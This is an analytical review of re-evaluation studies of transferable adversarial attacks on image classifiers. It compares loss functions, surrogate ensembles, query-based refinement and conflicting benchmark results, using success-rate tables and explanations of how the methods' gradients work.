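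A targeted perturbation also seems to need features that different networks associate with the target class. When Zhao, Liu and Larson removed the limit on the perturbation, recognizable parts of the target object appeared in the images. They also computed one perturbation per class using only a plain grey image, then added it to 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, this produced the target label 65.9% of the time.

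Such features take many iterations to build up, and in their tests targeted attacks kept improving long after untargeted ones had converged. Of the three usual additions to I-FGSM, only DI (random resizing) brought substantial targeted success by itself, while TI and momentum made little difference. DI transforms the image differently at every step, so a longer run also makes the perturbation work on more versions of the image.

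### Earlier comparisons stopped too soon

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that one team in a 2017 contest ran targeted attacks for ten steps on single networks and found success rates close to zero on other networks. Later papers typically used 20 steps or fewer.

Zhao, Liu and Larson compared three losses after 20, 100 and 300 steps, at a budget of 16/255. Every attack used DI, TI and momentum. Po+Trip, a loss from 2020, measures the distance to the target label in a way that makes the gradient grow during the attack, and adds a term that pushes the image away from its true class. The logit loss maximizes the surrogate's raw score for the target. The table gives targeted success rates for attacks from a ResNet-50, and the mean over all 12 pairs of four convolutional networks.

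| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| | 100 | 39.4% | 27.3% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| | 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Po+Trip | 20 | 26.7% | 18.8% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| | 100 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| | 300 | 54.7% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| Logit | 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
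| | 100 | 63.3% | 55.7% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| | 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% | 22.7% |

On DenseNet-121, the logit loss led cross-entropy by only 2.4 points after 20 steps but by 30 points after 300, so a 20-step test would have given little reason to prefer it. In another test, which used several surrogates similar to the victim, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 5 points after 20 steps but trailed it by 3 points after 100.

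*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), which proposes a way to fine-tune finished adversarial images, reports baseline figures close to the 300-step results here: 44.9%, 30.5% and 3.9% for cross-entropy on the same three victim models.

More steps don't make targeted transfer easy, though. From VGG-16 or Inception-v3, no attack in the 2021 study exceeded 14% on any victim.

### Cross-entropy and the logit loss

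Let zⱼ be the surrogate's raw score, or logit, for class j. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities pⱼ. With cross-entropy, a targeted attack minimizes −log pₜ, where t now stands for the target class. The derivative with respect to the target's logit is

∂L/∂zₜ = −(1 − pₜ),

which shrinks towards zero as the surrogate becomes convinced. The logit loss leaves out the softmax:

L = −zₜ, so ∂L/∂zₜ = −1.

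Suppose there are three classes, and the two other logits stay at 5 and 3 while the attack raises the target's.

| Target logit | Target probability | Derivative, cross-entropy | Derivative, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | −0.96 | −1 |
| 5 | 46.8% | −0.53 | −1 |
| 10 | 99.2% | −0.008 | −1 |
| 15 | 99.995% | −0.00005 | −1 |

Zhao, Liu and Larson conclude that cross-entropy stalls once the target probability is near 1, while the logit loss keeps pushing the image deeper into the target class.

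This explanation is incomplete, because I-FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry and MI-FGSM also rescales every gradient before adding it to the running sum. Shrinking the whole gradient by a constant therefore changes nothing. Written out in full, the cross-entropy gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − pₜ) · [ ∇zₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ∇zⱼ ], where wⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − pₜ) and j runs over the classes other than t.

The sign step discards the factor 1 − pₜ, at least until it becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so the two losses differ only in the direction of their gradients. Cross-entropy raises the target relative to its rivals, mostly the strongest one, which has 88% of the weight in the example, while the logit loss ignores the rivals and only raises the target. The sign step also discards gradient growth, so the same objection applies to Zhao, Liu and Larson's view that Po+Trip overshoots because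 its gradients grow.

A control experiment by Zhao, Liu and Larson supports the explanation based on direction. They tested the C&W loss, an older loss that pushes the target logit above the highest other logit without using the softmax. It did worse than the logit loss, by about 20% on average when attacks were transferred from a ResNet-50, and early in the attack it did worse even than cross-entropy. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target logit.

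*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that transfer depends on the gap between the target's logit and the others. One of its remedies divides all the logits by a constant before cross-entropy. With a constant of 5, the logits 10, 5 and 3 become 2, 1 and 0.6, and the target probability falls from 99.2% to 62%, so widening the gap can still lower the loss substantially. The paper reports better results than earlier attacks, but in the 2026 review its loss performs about as well as the logit loss (14.5% against 14.8%). Since the two losses have conflicting explanations, the reason for the logit loss's success remains unclear.

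The logit loss's advantage also depends on the target. For second-ranked targets, cross-entropy had the highest success rate of the three losses, at 89.9%, but for last-ranked targets it reached only 25.1%, less than half the logit loss's rate. On Google's image-recognition service, the logit loss produced the target label on 18 of 100 images and cross-entropy on 7, but each removed the true label on 51, so an untargeted test would have shown no difference between them.

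### Results against attacks that train extra models

TTP needs a separate generator for each target class, so covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 generators. The logit attack takes about three seconds per image to run 300 steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared the two on ten target classes, using either a ResNet-50 or four ResNets together.

| Budget | Surrogates | Victim | TTP | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
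| 16/255 | One | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| | One | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| | Four | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| | Four | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 8/255 | One | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| | One | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| | Four | DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| | Four | VGG-16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

At 16/255, TTP outperforms the logit attack with one surrogate, but the logit attack does better with four. A May 2021 version of the paper had only these results and called the logit attack competitive. The final version added results at 8/255 and claims that the logit attack does even better than the trained attacks. With one surrogate, the only support for that claim is at 8/255, where the logit attack leads by 7 points on DenseNet-121 and ties on VGG-16. The suggested reason for TTP's sharper decline at 8/255 is that its perturbations rely on large patterns resembling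 the target, which a tighter limit suppresses.

The other trained attack, FDA, uses small extra classifiers that recognize the target class in the surrogate's intermediate features. Its developers hadn't released their code, so Zhao, Liu and Larson could compare only with its published results for unlimited perturbations. On DenseNet-121, FDA reached 65.8%, cross-entropy 69.3%, the logit loss 84.1% and Po+Trip 88.1%. Plain cross-entropy beat FDA in this test, but the results don't show which attack is stronger under an ordinary perturbation limit.

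### The targeted tables of 2026

Wang and colleagues include several newer attacks designed for targeted use.

CFM (clean feature mixup) randomly mixes the surrogate's features for the adversarial image with its features for clean images of other things. The target class's features have to withstand this mixing, which should make them less dependent on one network. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes that CFM needs these additional images, unlike attacks that optimize only the adversarial image.

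The Everywhere attack divides the image into small regions and tries to add features of the target class to every region, so that they are present wherever the victim model looks for evidence.

M3D trains a generator against two classifiers at once. In its theory, transfer depends on how well the attack works on the surrogates and on how much models' predictions can differ on the resulting images. The generator therefore learns to reach the target class while reducing the difference between the two classifiers' predictions.

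The table gives the published averages over 13 networks and defences, followed by averages recalculated for the seven undefended victims other than ResNet-50.

| Attack | Designed for | On ResNet-50 | Published average | Seven undefended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Untargeted | 100.0% | 56.6% | 77.6% |
| M3D | Targeted | 88.5% | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| Everywhere | Targeted | 99.8% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
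| CFM | Targeted | 99.1% | 37.7% | 47.6% |
| TTP | Targeted | 71.1% | 29.9% | 36.6% |
| BSR | Untargeted | 100.0% | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | Untargeted | 100.0% | 23.8% | 25.9% |
| OPS | Untargeted | 84.4% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| ODI | Targeted | 98.8% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Logit | Targeted | 57.2% | 14.8% | 14.6% |
| Logit Margin | Targeted | 56.5% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| IDAA | Targeted | 34.3% | 8.7% | 11.3% |
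| FFT | Targeted | 97.3% | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| Po+Trip | Targeted | 100.0% | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| SU | Targeted | 100.0% | 10.8% | 5.4% |

L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, clearly performs best. It beats Everywhere on all seven undefended victims and beats or ties it on all five defences, although the review describes Everywhere as the state of the art on nearly all models and defences. Everywhere is the best only among the input methods designed for targeted use. On undefended victims, those four methods average 23%, while the five untargeted ones average 34%, which contradicts the review's claim that targeted input methods generally outperform untargeted ones.

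The text on losses has a similar problem. It says that Po+Trip, CFM and FFT work on intermediate features and consistently beat the two methods that work on logits. In the table, only CFM consistently beats them, and Po+Trip is itself a loss on logits. FFT refines images made by another attack, so its low rank may reflect a weak starting attack. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, FFT raised the success rate of the cross-entropy attack on VGG-16 from 30.5% to 49.3%.

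OPS's published average should also be treated with caution. It matches CFM's only because of OPS's results against the defences. On undefended models, OPS succeeds half as often as CFM. Against four of the five defences, every other attack in the table succeeds at most 3.5% of the time, while OPS's reported rates are between 36% and 49%. Those rates look more like a count of all misclassifications than of images given the target label.

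Some published gains reverse on re-evaluation. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduced SU and reports an average gain of 6% over ODI when each is combined with other methods. SU makes the perturbation work on a random crop as well as the whole image, while ODI pastes the image onto random 3D objects. In the 2026 table, however, ODI succeeds four times as often as SU on undefended victims. The SU paper ran both methods with DI, TI and momentum, while the review uses momentum alone by default. If the review ran SU without DI, the poor result would fit what Zhao, Liu and Larson found about the three additions.

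CFM's lead has better support. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) also treats CFM as the strongest earlier attack, and improves on it from 8.9% to 13.1% on a set of harder victims with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The new method overtakes the others only after about 50 steps, so a 20-step test would again have missed the gain.

### The logit attack's failures on its own surrogate

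A targeted attack with 300 steps and full access to a network should almost always succeed on that network. Zhao, Liu and Larson described cross-entropy and the logit loss as equally perfect on the surrogate, but the logit attack's success rate in the 2026 table is only 57.2%.

Both studies use the same number of steps and the same budget. The step size is 1.6/255 instead of 2/255, but step size hardly mattered in the 2021 tests.

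The logit attack and Logit Margin are within two points of each other in every column, which suggests that their low results share a cause, such as the augmentation that the library runs with both. The logit loss also has a possible weakness, because it ignores rival classes. It rates a target logit of 14 with a rival at 15, which is a failure, above a target logit of 12 with a rival at 8, which is a success. But this should have hurt the logit attack in 2021 too, and Logit Margin, which accounts for rival classes, still reaches only 56.5%.

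The surrogate may also have changed, if Wang and colleagues used the newer ResNet weights they recommend and the 2021 study used the older ones. Between the two studies, the logit attack's success fell from 62.7% to 22.8% on VGG-16 but rose from 9.4% to 19.4% on Inception-v3. Running the attack badly should have lowered its success on both models. TTP doesn't use the surrogate once its generators are trained, and its success on VGG-16 fell much less, from 78.6% in 2021 to 71.8% in 2026. But new weights can't be the only cause, since L2T and Po+Trip reach 100% on ResNet-50.

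The review refers readers to TransferAttack's code for each attack's detailed settings. Running the logit loss in that code with and without DI and TI, on both sets of ResNet weights, would distinguish between these explanations.

Fixing the logit attack's failures on the surrogate might not change which attack ranks first. If the images that failed there had succeeded and then transferred as often as the rest, the attack's average on undefended victims would rise from 14.6% to about 25%, still far below CFM's 47.6%. But this estimate assumes that the transfer rate of successful images stays the same, and the 2021 results on VGG-16 suggest that the right settings or weights could raise that rate too.

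## Re-evaluations of attacks that use several surrogates

Extra surrogates can greatly improve a transfer attack, as the logit attack's results with four ResNets showed. The simplest method is to average the surrogates, but later papers claim that weighting them or combining their gradients in more sophisticated ways transfers better. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, four such schemes did about as well as the plain average or worse. TransferBench found similar results for attacks that adjust their ensemble by querying the victim.

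### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

The usual argument for an ensemble is that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* explains. Yao, Zhang and colleagues offer some theory for this in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, splitting an ensemble attack's transfer error into vulnerability, diversity and a constant.

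The first ensemble attack, from 2017, averages the surrogates' predicted probabilities. The MI-FGSM paper added two alternatives, averaging the logits and averaging the losses. If pₖ is the probability that surrogate k gives to the true class, and zₖ is its list of logits, the attack maximizes one of these:

Probabilities: −log( (1/m) · Σₖ pₖ )

Logits: −log of the true class's probability under softmax( (1/m) · Σₖ zₖ )

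Losses: −(1/m) · Σₖ log pₖ

All three can give surrogates unequal influence on the attack, even though they look like equal weighting. With two surrogates and two classes, dₖ is surrogate k's logit for the true class minus its logit for the other class. The derivative of the ensemble loss with respect to dₖ measures surrogate k's influence. The table gives one surrogate's share of the total influence when the other gives the true class a probability of 50%.

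| Quantity averaged | Share on a surrogate that is 99% sure of the true class | Share on a surrogate that is 1% sure of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Logits | 50% | 50% |
| Losses | 2% | 66% |

In this example, averaging the losses gives most of the weight to the surrogate that the attack has already fooled, averaging the probabilities gives most of it to the undecided surrogate, and averaging the logits weights both equally. So an attack that outperforms one kind of plain ensemble doesn't necessarily outperform the other two. Wang and colleagues credit their plain ensemble to the 2017 paper.

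### What SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER add

SVRE, introduced in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), tries to reduce the disagreement between the surrogates' gradients. It first computes the average gradient ḡ over all surrogates at the current image xₜ. It then takes several inner steps, each with one randomly chosen surrogate k, and corrects that surrogate's gradient at the inner image x̃ to

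∇Lₖ(x̃) − ∇Lₖ(xₜ) + ḡ(xₜ).

Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 1, while surrogate k's gradient has fallen from 3 to 2.5 since the inner steps began. An uncorrected step would use 2.5, but SVRE uses 0.5. This correction keeps one surrogate's unusually steep loss from dominating the direction. After the inner steps, the attack updates the real image using the gradients accumulated over those steps.

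AdaEA, from *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), adjusts each surrogate's weight in the ensemble during the attack. It also filters the gradient to reduce conflicts between surrogates. CWA (common weakness attack) looks for images that are in flat regions of the loss and close to a local optimum of every surrogate. It tries to bring those optima closer together by aligning the surrogates' gradients.

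SMER instead tries to preserve the differences between surrogates. In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, Tang and colleagues (2024) object that SVRE and AdaEA merge the surrogates into one average gradient at each step. SMER lets each surrogate update the perturbation separately and uses reinforcement learning to choose weights that maximize the attack's loss. Tang and colleagues claim that SMER significantly outperforms recent ensemble attacks, especially when surrogates and victims have different types of architecture.

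### The plain ensemble in the 2026 table

Wang and colleagues ran these attacks with four convolutional surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. In their summary, they call equal weighting "suboptimal" and say all four schemes outperform it. The published averages don't support this. They also include the four surrogates, which the plain ensemble fools at least 99.4% of the time. The four transformers are a better test of transfer because they weren't among the surrogates.

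The last column of the table below comes from an earlier run, published in 2024 with the *TransferAttack* library. That run used other convolutional networks and a different set of 1,000 images, but the same four transformers as victims. All figures are success rates. The means over transformers and defences were recalculated from the individual results.

| Attack | Published average, 2026 | Four transformers, 2026 | Five defences, 2026 | Four transformers, 2024 |
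|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 66.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 56.2% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 58.6% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 55.3% | 48.7% | not tested |
| CWA | 59.7% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 53.3% |

AdaEA is the only one of the four with a higher published average than the plain ensemble, by 0.3 points. That lead comes entirely from one defence, HGD, a network designed to remove the perturbation, and the two averages are the same over the other 12 columns. AdaEA was proposed partly as a remedy for poor transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but on transformers it ties with the plain ensemble in both runs.

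SMER does best of the five on transformers, by 0.9 points. Most of that comes from Swin, where it gains 3.4 points, and it does slightly worse than the plain ensemble on PiT. Tang and colleagues claimed the clearest advantage for this kind of transfer, so a gain this small is disappointing. It's also close to the variation Zhao and colleagues saw when they repeated their own experiments on 1,000 images.

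SVRE has the strongest evidence of a real gain. In the 2024 run it beat the plain ensemble on all four transformers, by 1.4 to 3.3 points, but the advantage disappeared in 2026. SVRE also uses more computation. With four surrogates, the plain ensemble needs four gradients per step, while SVRE with 16 inner steps needs at least 20. Nobody seems to have tested the plain ensemble with the same number of gradients, for example by adding transformed copies of the image.

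CWA's weak result in 2026 may be due more to its settings than to the method itself. It fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, on only 87.1% of images, while it fooled the other three almost every time. On transformers, it trailed the plain ensemble by 15 points in 2026 but by only about three in 2024.

The gain comes from the averaging itself. MI-FGSM succeeds on 22.8% of images against the four transformers when ResNet-50 is the only surrogate, and using four surrogates raises that by almost 32 percentage points. In the 2026 run, no weighting scheme adds as much as one more point.

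Some of those 32 points may come from the extra gradients rather than the extra networks. DI, which computes one gradient per step on one ResNet-50, reaches 40.5% on the transformers. DEM, which averages several resized copies, reaches 65.3%, 11 points above the plain ensemble of four networks. OPS reaches 94.8% from one ResNet-50, though probably with far more computation. An attacker could combine an augmentation with an ensemble, but if they can compute only a few gradients per step, they might do better to use transformed images than to add more convolutional surrogates.

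### Three attacks that start from one network

The 2026 table also includes Ghost Networks, LGV and MoreBayesian (listed as MBA). According to its caption, all the attacks used the four convolutional surrogates, but the results suggest otherwise.

Ghost Networks turns one network into many slightly different ones by randomly switching off some of its units (dropout) and perturbing its shortcut connections. It fools ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but VGG-16 on 77.4%, MobileNet-v2 on 70.6% and Inception-v3 on 51.6%. Every attack that clearly used all four networks fools each of the last three on at least 95% of images. These results are what one would expect if Ghost Networks had used only ResNet-50. In the 2024 run, Wang and colleagues' library listed the method under surrogate modification, and its success rate again peaked on a single network, ResNet-101.

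LGV fools Inception-v3 only 80.6% of the time, which also suggests that it started from a single network. Its developers designed it to start from one network, and the version in Torchattacks, another attack library, also takes one initial model. MoreBayesian's results are weaker evidence, because it fools all four convolutional networks at least 96.5% of the time. But it also starts from one network, a ResNet-50 in its developers' ImageNet tests.

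The comparison is therefore probably between four architectures and many versions of a single architecture. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of "self-ensemble" methods such as Ghost Networks to a lack of diversity among the networks. They may be right, but MoreBayesian is also a self-ensemble and has the best average in the table, 74.1%.

Ghost Networks looks much better when compared with MI-FGSM from the same ResNet-50, gaining between 4 and 20 points on six of the seven other undefended victims. The exception is Swin, where its success rate is printed as 9.9%, below even I-FGSM's 15.7%. That figure is probably missing a digit, because Ghost Networks reached 42.3% on Swin in the 2024 run and its rates on the other three transformers barely changed between the two runs. The published average of 43.9% includes the 9.9%, so it is probably a couple of points too low.

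MoreBayesian is the best attack in the ensemble table, and the mismatch makes its lead over the plain ensemble more impressive in one respect. It succeeds 71.0% of the time on the transformers, almost 17 points more than four ordinary networks together. But the attacker has to fine-tune the surrogate first, and among attacks that retrain a ResNet-50, DRA does better, with 82.0% on the same four victims.

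LGV reaches 44.6% on the transformers, 26 points less than MoreBayesian. In TA-Bench, where both methods used one network per step, the gap was less than half as large. Wang and colleagues describe LGV as attacking its networks one after another and MoreBayesian as averaging the loss over several. If their code matches this description, MoreBayesian computes several times as many gradients in ten steps, which could partly explain why the gap is larger than in TA-Bench.

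### Attacks that query the victim a few times

Some ensemble attacks also query the victim model and use its outputs to improve the next attempt. These are not pure transfer attacks, but they can use very few queries. Fabio Brau and colleagues built *TransferBench* to test whether those queries help.

The attacker alternates between computing a perturbation on the surrogates with fixed ensemble parameters, such as one weight per surrogate, and updating those parameters based on the victim's response to the perturbed image. BASES, introduced in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), adjusts the weights of 20 surrogates in this way. Its developers report that targeted attacks succeed after three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than existing methods need.

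Three queries are very few for tuning 20 weights, so on many images the attack must have succeeded after little or no tuning. Much of the result could therefore come from the large pool of surrogates. A control with the same surrogates and fixed weights would show how much.

*TransferBench* covers eight attacks that use queries. In their original papers, Subspace, Hybrid and DSA used three surrogates; SimbaODS, GFCS and GAA used four; DSWEA used ten; and BASES used 20. Comparing the published success rates would not separate the effect of each attack from the effect of its surrogates. Brau and colleagues instead fixed the surrogates in each scenario and gave every attack the same query limit. They also included attacks that use no queries, such as a plain average of the surrogates, and tested 15 attacks in total on 11 victims.

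There are three types of scenario. In the homogeneous type, the surrogates have architectures similar to the victim's. In the heterogeneous type, the surrogates come from other architectural families. In the third type, the architectures are similar but the victim is robust.

Brau and colleagues found that attack success depended mostly on the surrogate pool. It was high when the surrogates resembled the victim and fell sharply when they came from other model families. With mismatched surrogates, the specialized attacks did worse than the baselines. The researchers conclude that most of the gains in earlier papers came from similarity between surrogate and victim, not from the design of the algorithm.

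They also separated two uses of a query. An attacker can use it to check whether an image worked, and may also use the result to choose new weights. The control used queries only to check for success, and it outperformed the attacks that also updated the weights. Repeated attempts can raise success a lot without any learning. If each of five images had an independent 40% chance of fooling the victim, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. Attempts on the same photograph are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but anyone who compares a five-query attack with a single attempt will mistakenly credit some of that gain to the weights.

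Brau and colleagues write in their poster that refinement never beats the plain average, but in the abstract of *TransferBench* they write that it offers "little to no benefit". The abstract's wording is safer to rely on. Either way, the result contradicts the original claims, and it comes from a benchmark paper in which Brau and colleagues weren't promoting an attack of their own.

The benchmark reports success rates and the average number of queries per success. Readers need both, because fooling additional images can raise an attack's average. For example, if attack A fools 50 of 100 images with one query each, and attack B fools the same 50 with one query each and another 30 with five each, A averages one query per success and B averages 2.5.

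Robust victims remained an open problem for all the attacks. *RobustBlack* had argued in 2024 that researchers mostly tested attacks against weak defences and drew conclusions that don't hold for stronger ones. In the 2026 ensemble table, four surrogates raise MI-FGSM's success rate against the adversarially trained victim only from 40.6% to 43.4%, and much of that rate may be ordinary errors. DRA reaches 70.8% with a single retrained surrogate.

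### Changing the pool instead of the weights

Several attacks from 2025 change the surrogates the attacker uses. Selective Ensemble Attack, from *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), chooses a new set of surrogates as the attack proceeds, so it draws on more networks in total without increasing the computation per step. The paper reports an 8.5% gain when the attack uses four networks at a time from a pool of 20. Li (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, uses networks saved at different points in one training run and claims that they beat ensembles of several architectures. Cao (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, augments the surrogates themselves.

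The 2026 ensemble table includes none of the three. For Selective Ensemble Attack, the most useful comparison would be with an attack that picks four of the same 20 networks at random in every step. That would separate the benefit of the selection rule from that of a larger pool. TransferBench gives good reason to expect that the larger pool would matter more.

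## Where the re-evaluations contradict each other

A method can rank first in its family in one re-evaluation and barely beat the baseline in another. Three of the five conflicts below are mainly between TransferAttackEval and the 2026 review, so it helps to know first how closely their results agree on an attack tested in nearly the same way in both.

### One attack in two studies

Zhao et al. and Wang et al. both ran MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM for ten steps, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table compares these two attacks' success rates with those of three attacks that don't use an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The VGG victim is VGG-19 in the earlier study and VGG-16 in the later one.

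| Attack | Source of the perturbation | VGG, Zhao and colleagues | VGG, Wang and colleagues | Inception-v3, Zhao and colleagues | Inception-v3, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| NI-FGSM | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 38.9% |
| DSM | Specially trained surrogate | 90.8% | 96.5% | 57.3% | 74.9% |
| CDA | Generator | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
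| GAPF (LTP in the review) | Generator | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% |

MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM lost between 16 and 22 points, while the other three attacks lost at most two. If the victims or the images had become much harder to attack, DSM should have lost points too, but it gained 18 on Inception-v3, perhaps because the review added momentum to it. The generators' results are weaker evidence against that explanation, since an attack that succeeds 99% of the time can keep a success rate close to 100% even against a somewhat harder victim.

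The most likely cause is therefore a different ResNet-50. This remains an inference, because Wang and colleagues recommend the newer torchvision weights but name only the architecture in their list of models. The targeted logit attack fits this explanation only partly, since its success fell on VGG-16 but rose on Inception-v3. The vision transformer may also differ between the studies, since CDA's success on it fell from 82.1% to 38.3% even though CDA doesn't use the surrogate at attack time.

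TA-Bench adds a third possible version of ResNet-50, because Li and colleagues took all their networks from timm, another public collection of pretrained models. They also restored each victim's usual resizing and cropping, but this change matters less. It raised the victims' mean accuracy against I-FGSM attacks generated on ResNet-50 only from 86.16% to 87.79%.

Because of these differences, an attack's lead over a baseline in the same study is more informative than its raw success rate.

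### Admix against DI

Admix came last among the augmentations in TransferAttackEval, where each used five copies. In the 2026 review, Admix beats DI, with a published average of 56.6% against 49.6%, but DEM, which resembles DI with several copies, averages 68.1%.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 50 | 10 |
| Momentum | No | Yes |
| Copies per step | 5 for every attack | Not printed; DI is described with one |
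| DI, undefended victims | 76.2% | 50.9% |
| SI, undefended victims | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| Admix, undefended victims | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Admix's average hardly changed between the studies, while DI's fell by 25 points. The victim models differ, but results on the two that nearly match also shifted in Admix's favor. DI lost 28 points on VGG, where Admix lost four, and 13 points on Inception-v3, where Admix gained 14.

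DI used far more computation in the earlier test. Five copies over 50 steps require 250 gradients, compared with ten for a ten-step attack with one copy. Zhao and colleagues applied DI's transformation with a probability of 0.7. If the review used the same probability and one copy, the whole attack would use only about seven resized images.

In the equal-copy test, increasing the number of copies from one to 20 added 11 points to DI, about the size of Admix's present lead over it. That makes extra computation a plausible explanation for the lead, but it remains unproven because Zhang and colleagues found little benefit from extra copies on VGG-16.

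The two studies may also have tested different versions of Admix, since Zhao and colleagues seem to have dropped its five scaled copies. In the review, Admix beats SI by almost 13 points on undefended victims, a gap one might expect if Admix kept those copies and used three times as many gradients as SI.

Mixing helped in the Admix paper even without extra gradients, but Li and colleagues found that adding it to scaling weakened the combined optimizer by about a point.

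Momentum is a less likely cause, because when Zhao and colleagues also added MI or DI to attacks from other families, the order within each family stayed largely the same.

### Shifting the image or blurring the gradient

The re-evaluations disagree about how well TI performs, though they didn't all run the same attack. TI ranks near the top of the augmentations in TransferAttackEval, but below plain PGD on convolutional victims in the 18-victim study by Yu and colleagues, and level with MI-FGSM in the 2026 review.

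| Study | Form of TI | Steps | TI | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Shifts the image by up to two pixels, five copies | 50 | 72.6% | PGD, 54.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, convolutional victims | Probably blurs the gradient | 40 | 28.8% | PGD, 34.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, undefended victims | Blurs the gradient | 10 | 31.1% | MI-FGSM, 34.3% |

Yu and colleagues report fooling rates, and the others report success rates.

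Averaging over shifted images means computing a gradient for each shift s, moving it back into place and adding the results:

ḡ = Σₛ wₛ · T₋ₛ( ∇L(Tₛ(x)) ),

where Tₛ shifts an image by s pixels and wₛ is the weight of that shift. The shortcut assumes that a small shift leaves the gradient unchanged, so it replaces ∇L(Tₛ(x)) with ∇L(x). What remains is a weighted average of neighbouring entries in a single gradient, which is a blur.

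The blur can change the attack considerably. If three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 0.9, −0.3 and 0.9, a blur with equal weights changes the middle value to 0.5, so the attack brightens a pixel that the surrogate's gradient would darken. Neighbouring pixels then tend to change in the same direction, which makes the perturbation smoother. Averaging over actual shifts doesn't force this smoothness if the gradient changes when the image shifts.

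The results against DiffPure support this distinction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DiffPure works well against fine-grained noise but poorly against smooth perturbations. Their shifted TI succeeds against it 16.1% of the time, the same as DI and only three points more than PGD. In the review by Wang and colleagues, blurred TI succeeds 32.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM and 38.3% for patch-wise PI-FGSM, which also spreads changes over neighbouring pixels.

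DiffPure also explains why TI appears to tie with MI-FGSM. The published averages are 38.8% for TI and 38.3% for MI-FGSM, but excluding DiffPure changes them to 39.3% and 40.4%. Against the transformer Swin, blurred TI trails MI-FGSM by nine percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues clearly implemented TI differently, and Li and colleagues found shifting more effective than blurring in their setting. It is less clear how much of TI's fall this difference explains, because the shifted version in TransferAttackEval also used more copies and more steps.

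### FIA and NAA against momentum

FIA and NAA far outperform the other feature-level attacks in TransferAttackEval, but in the 2026 review they average 41.0% and 40.5%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM.

The next table gives their leads over MI-FGSM in percentage points, which partly removes the difference in baselines.

| Attack and victim | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
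| FIA on VGG | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| NAA on VGG | 17.2 | 3.7 |
| FIA on Inception-v3 | 32.6 | 2.8 |
| NAA on Inception-v3 | 29.2 | 0.8 |

TA-Bench is closer to the earlier result. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Li and colleagues report a victim accuracy of 82.42% under MI-FGSM and 12 to 14 points less under NAA and FIA. NAA and FIA therefore remained the stronger attacks with half the budget and different victims. Li and colleagues chose the layer separately for each surrogate, so the two methods can beat MI-FGSM when set up well.

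An obvious difference is that Zhao and colleagues ran FIA and NAA for 50 steps, while the review ran them for ten. But a feature-level attack can do well in ten steps. RPA, which keeps FIA's general approach but computes the feature weights from images masked in patches of several sizes, averages 59.5% in the same table from Wang and colleagues. Either RPA's weights are much better than FIA's, or FIA had some other disadvantage.

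In the review, NAA fooled its surrogate, a ResNet-50, on only 84.7% of images, while MI-FGSM fooled it on 99.9%. TransferAttackEval has no column for the surrogate, but it includes a model behind a simple filter, which NAA fooled 99.9% of the time and PGD fooled every time. These rates suggest that the model behind the filter was the surrogate. An attack that fails on its own surrogate for 15% of images has probably stopped too early or disrupted an unsuitable layer. FIA fooled the surrogate 98.0% of the time, so failure on the surrogate can't explain FIA's weak transfer.

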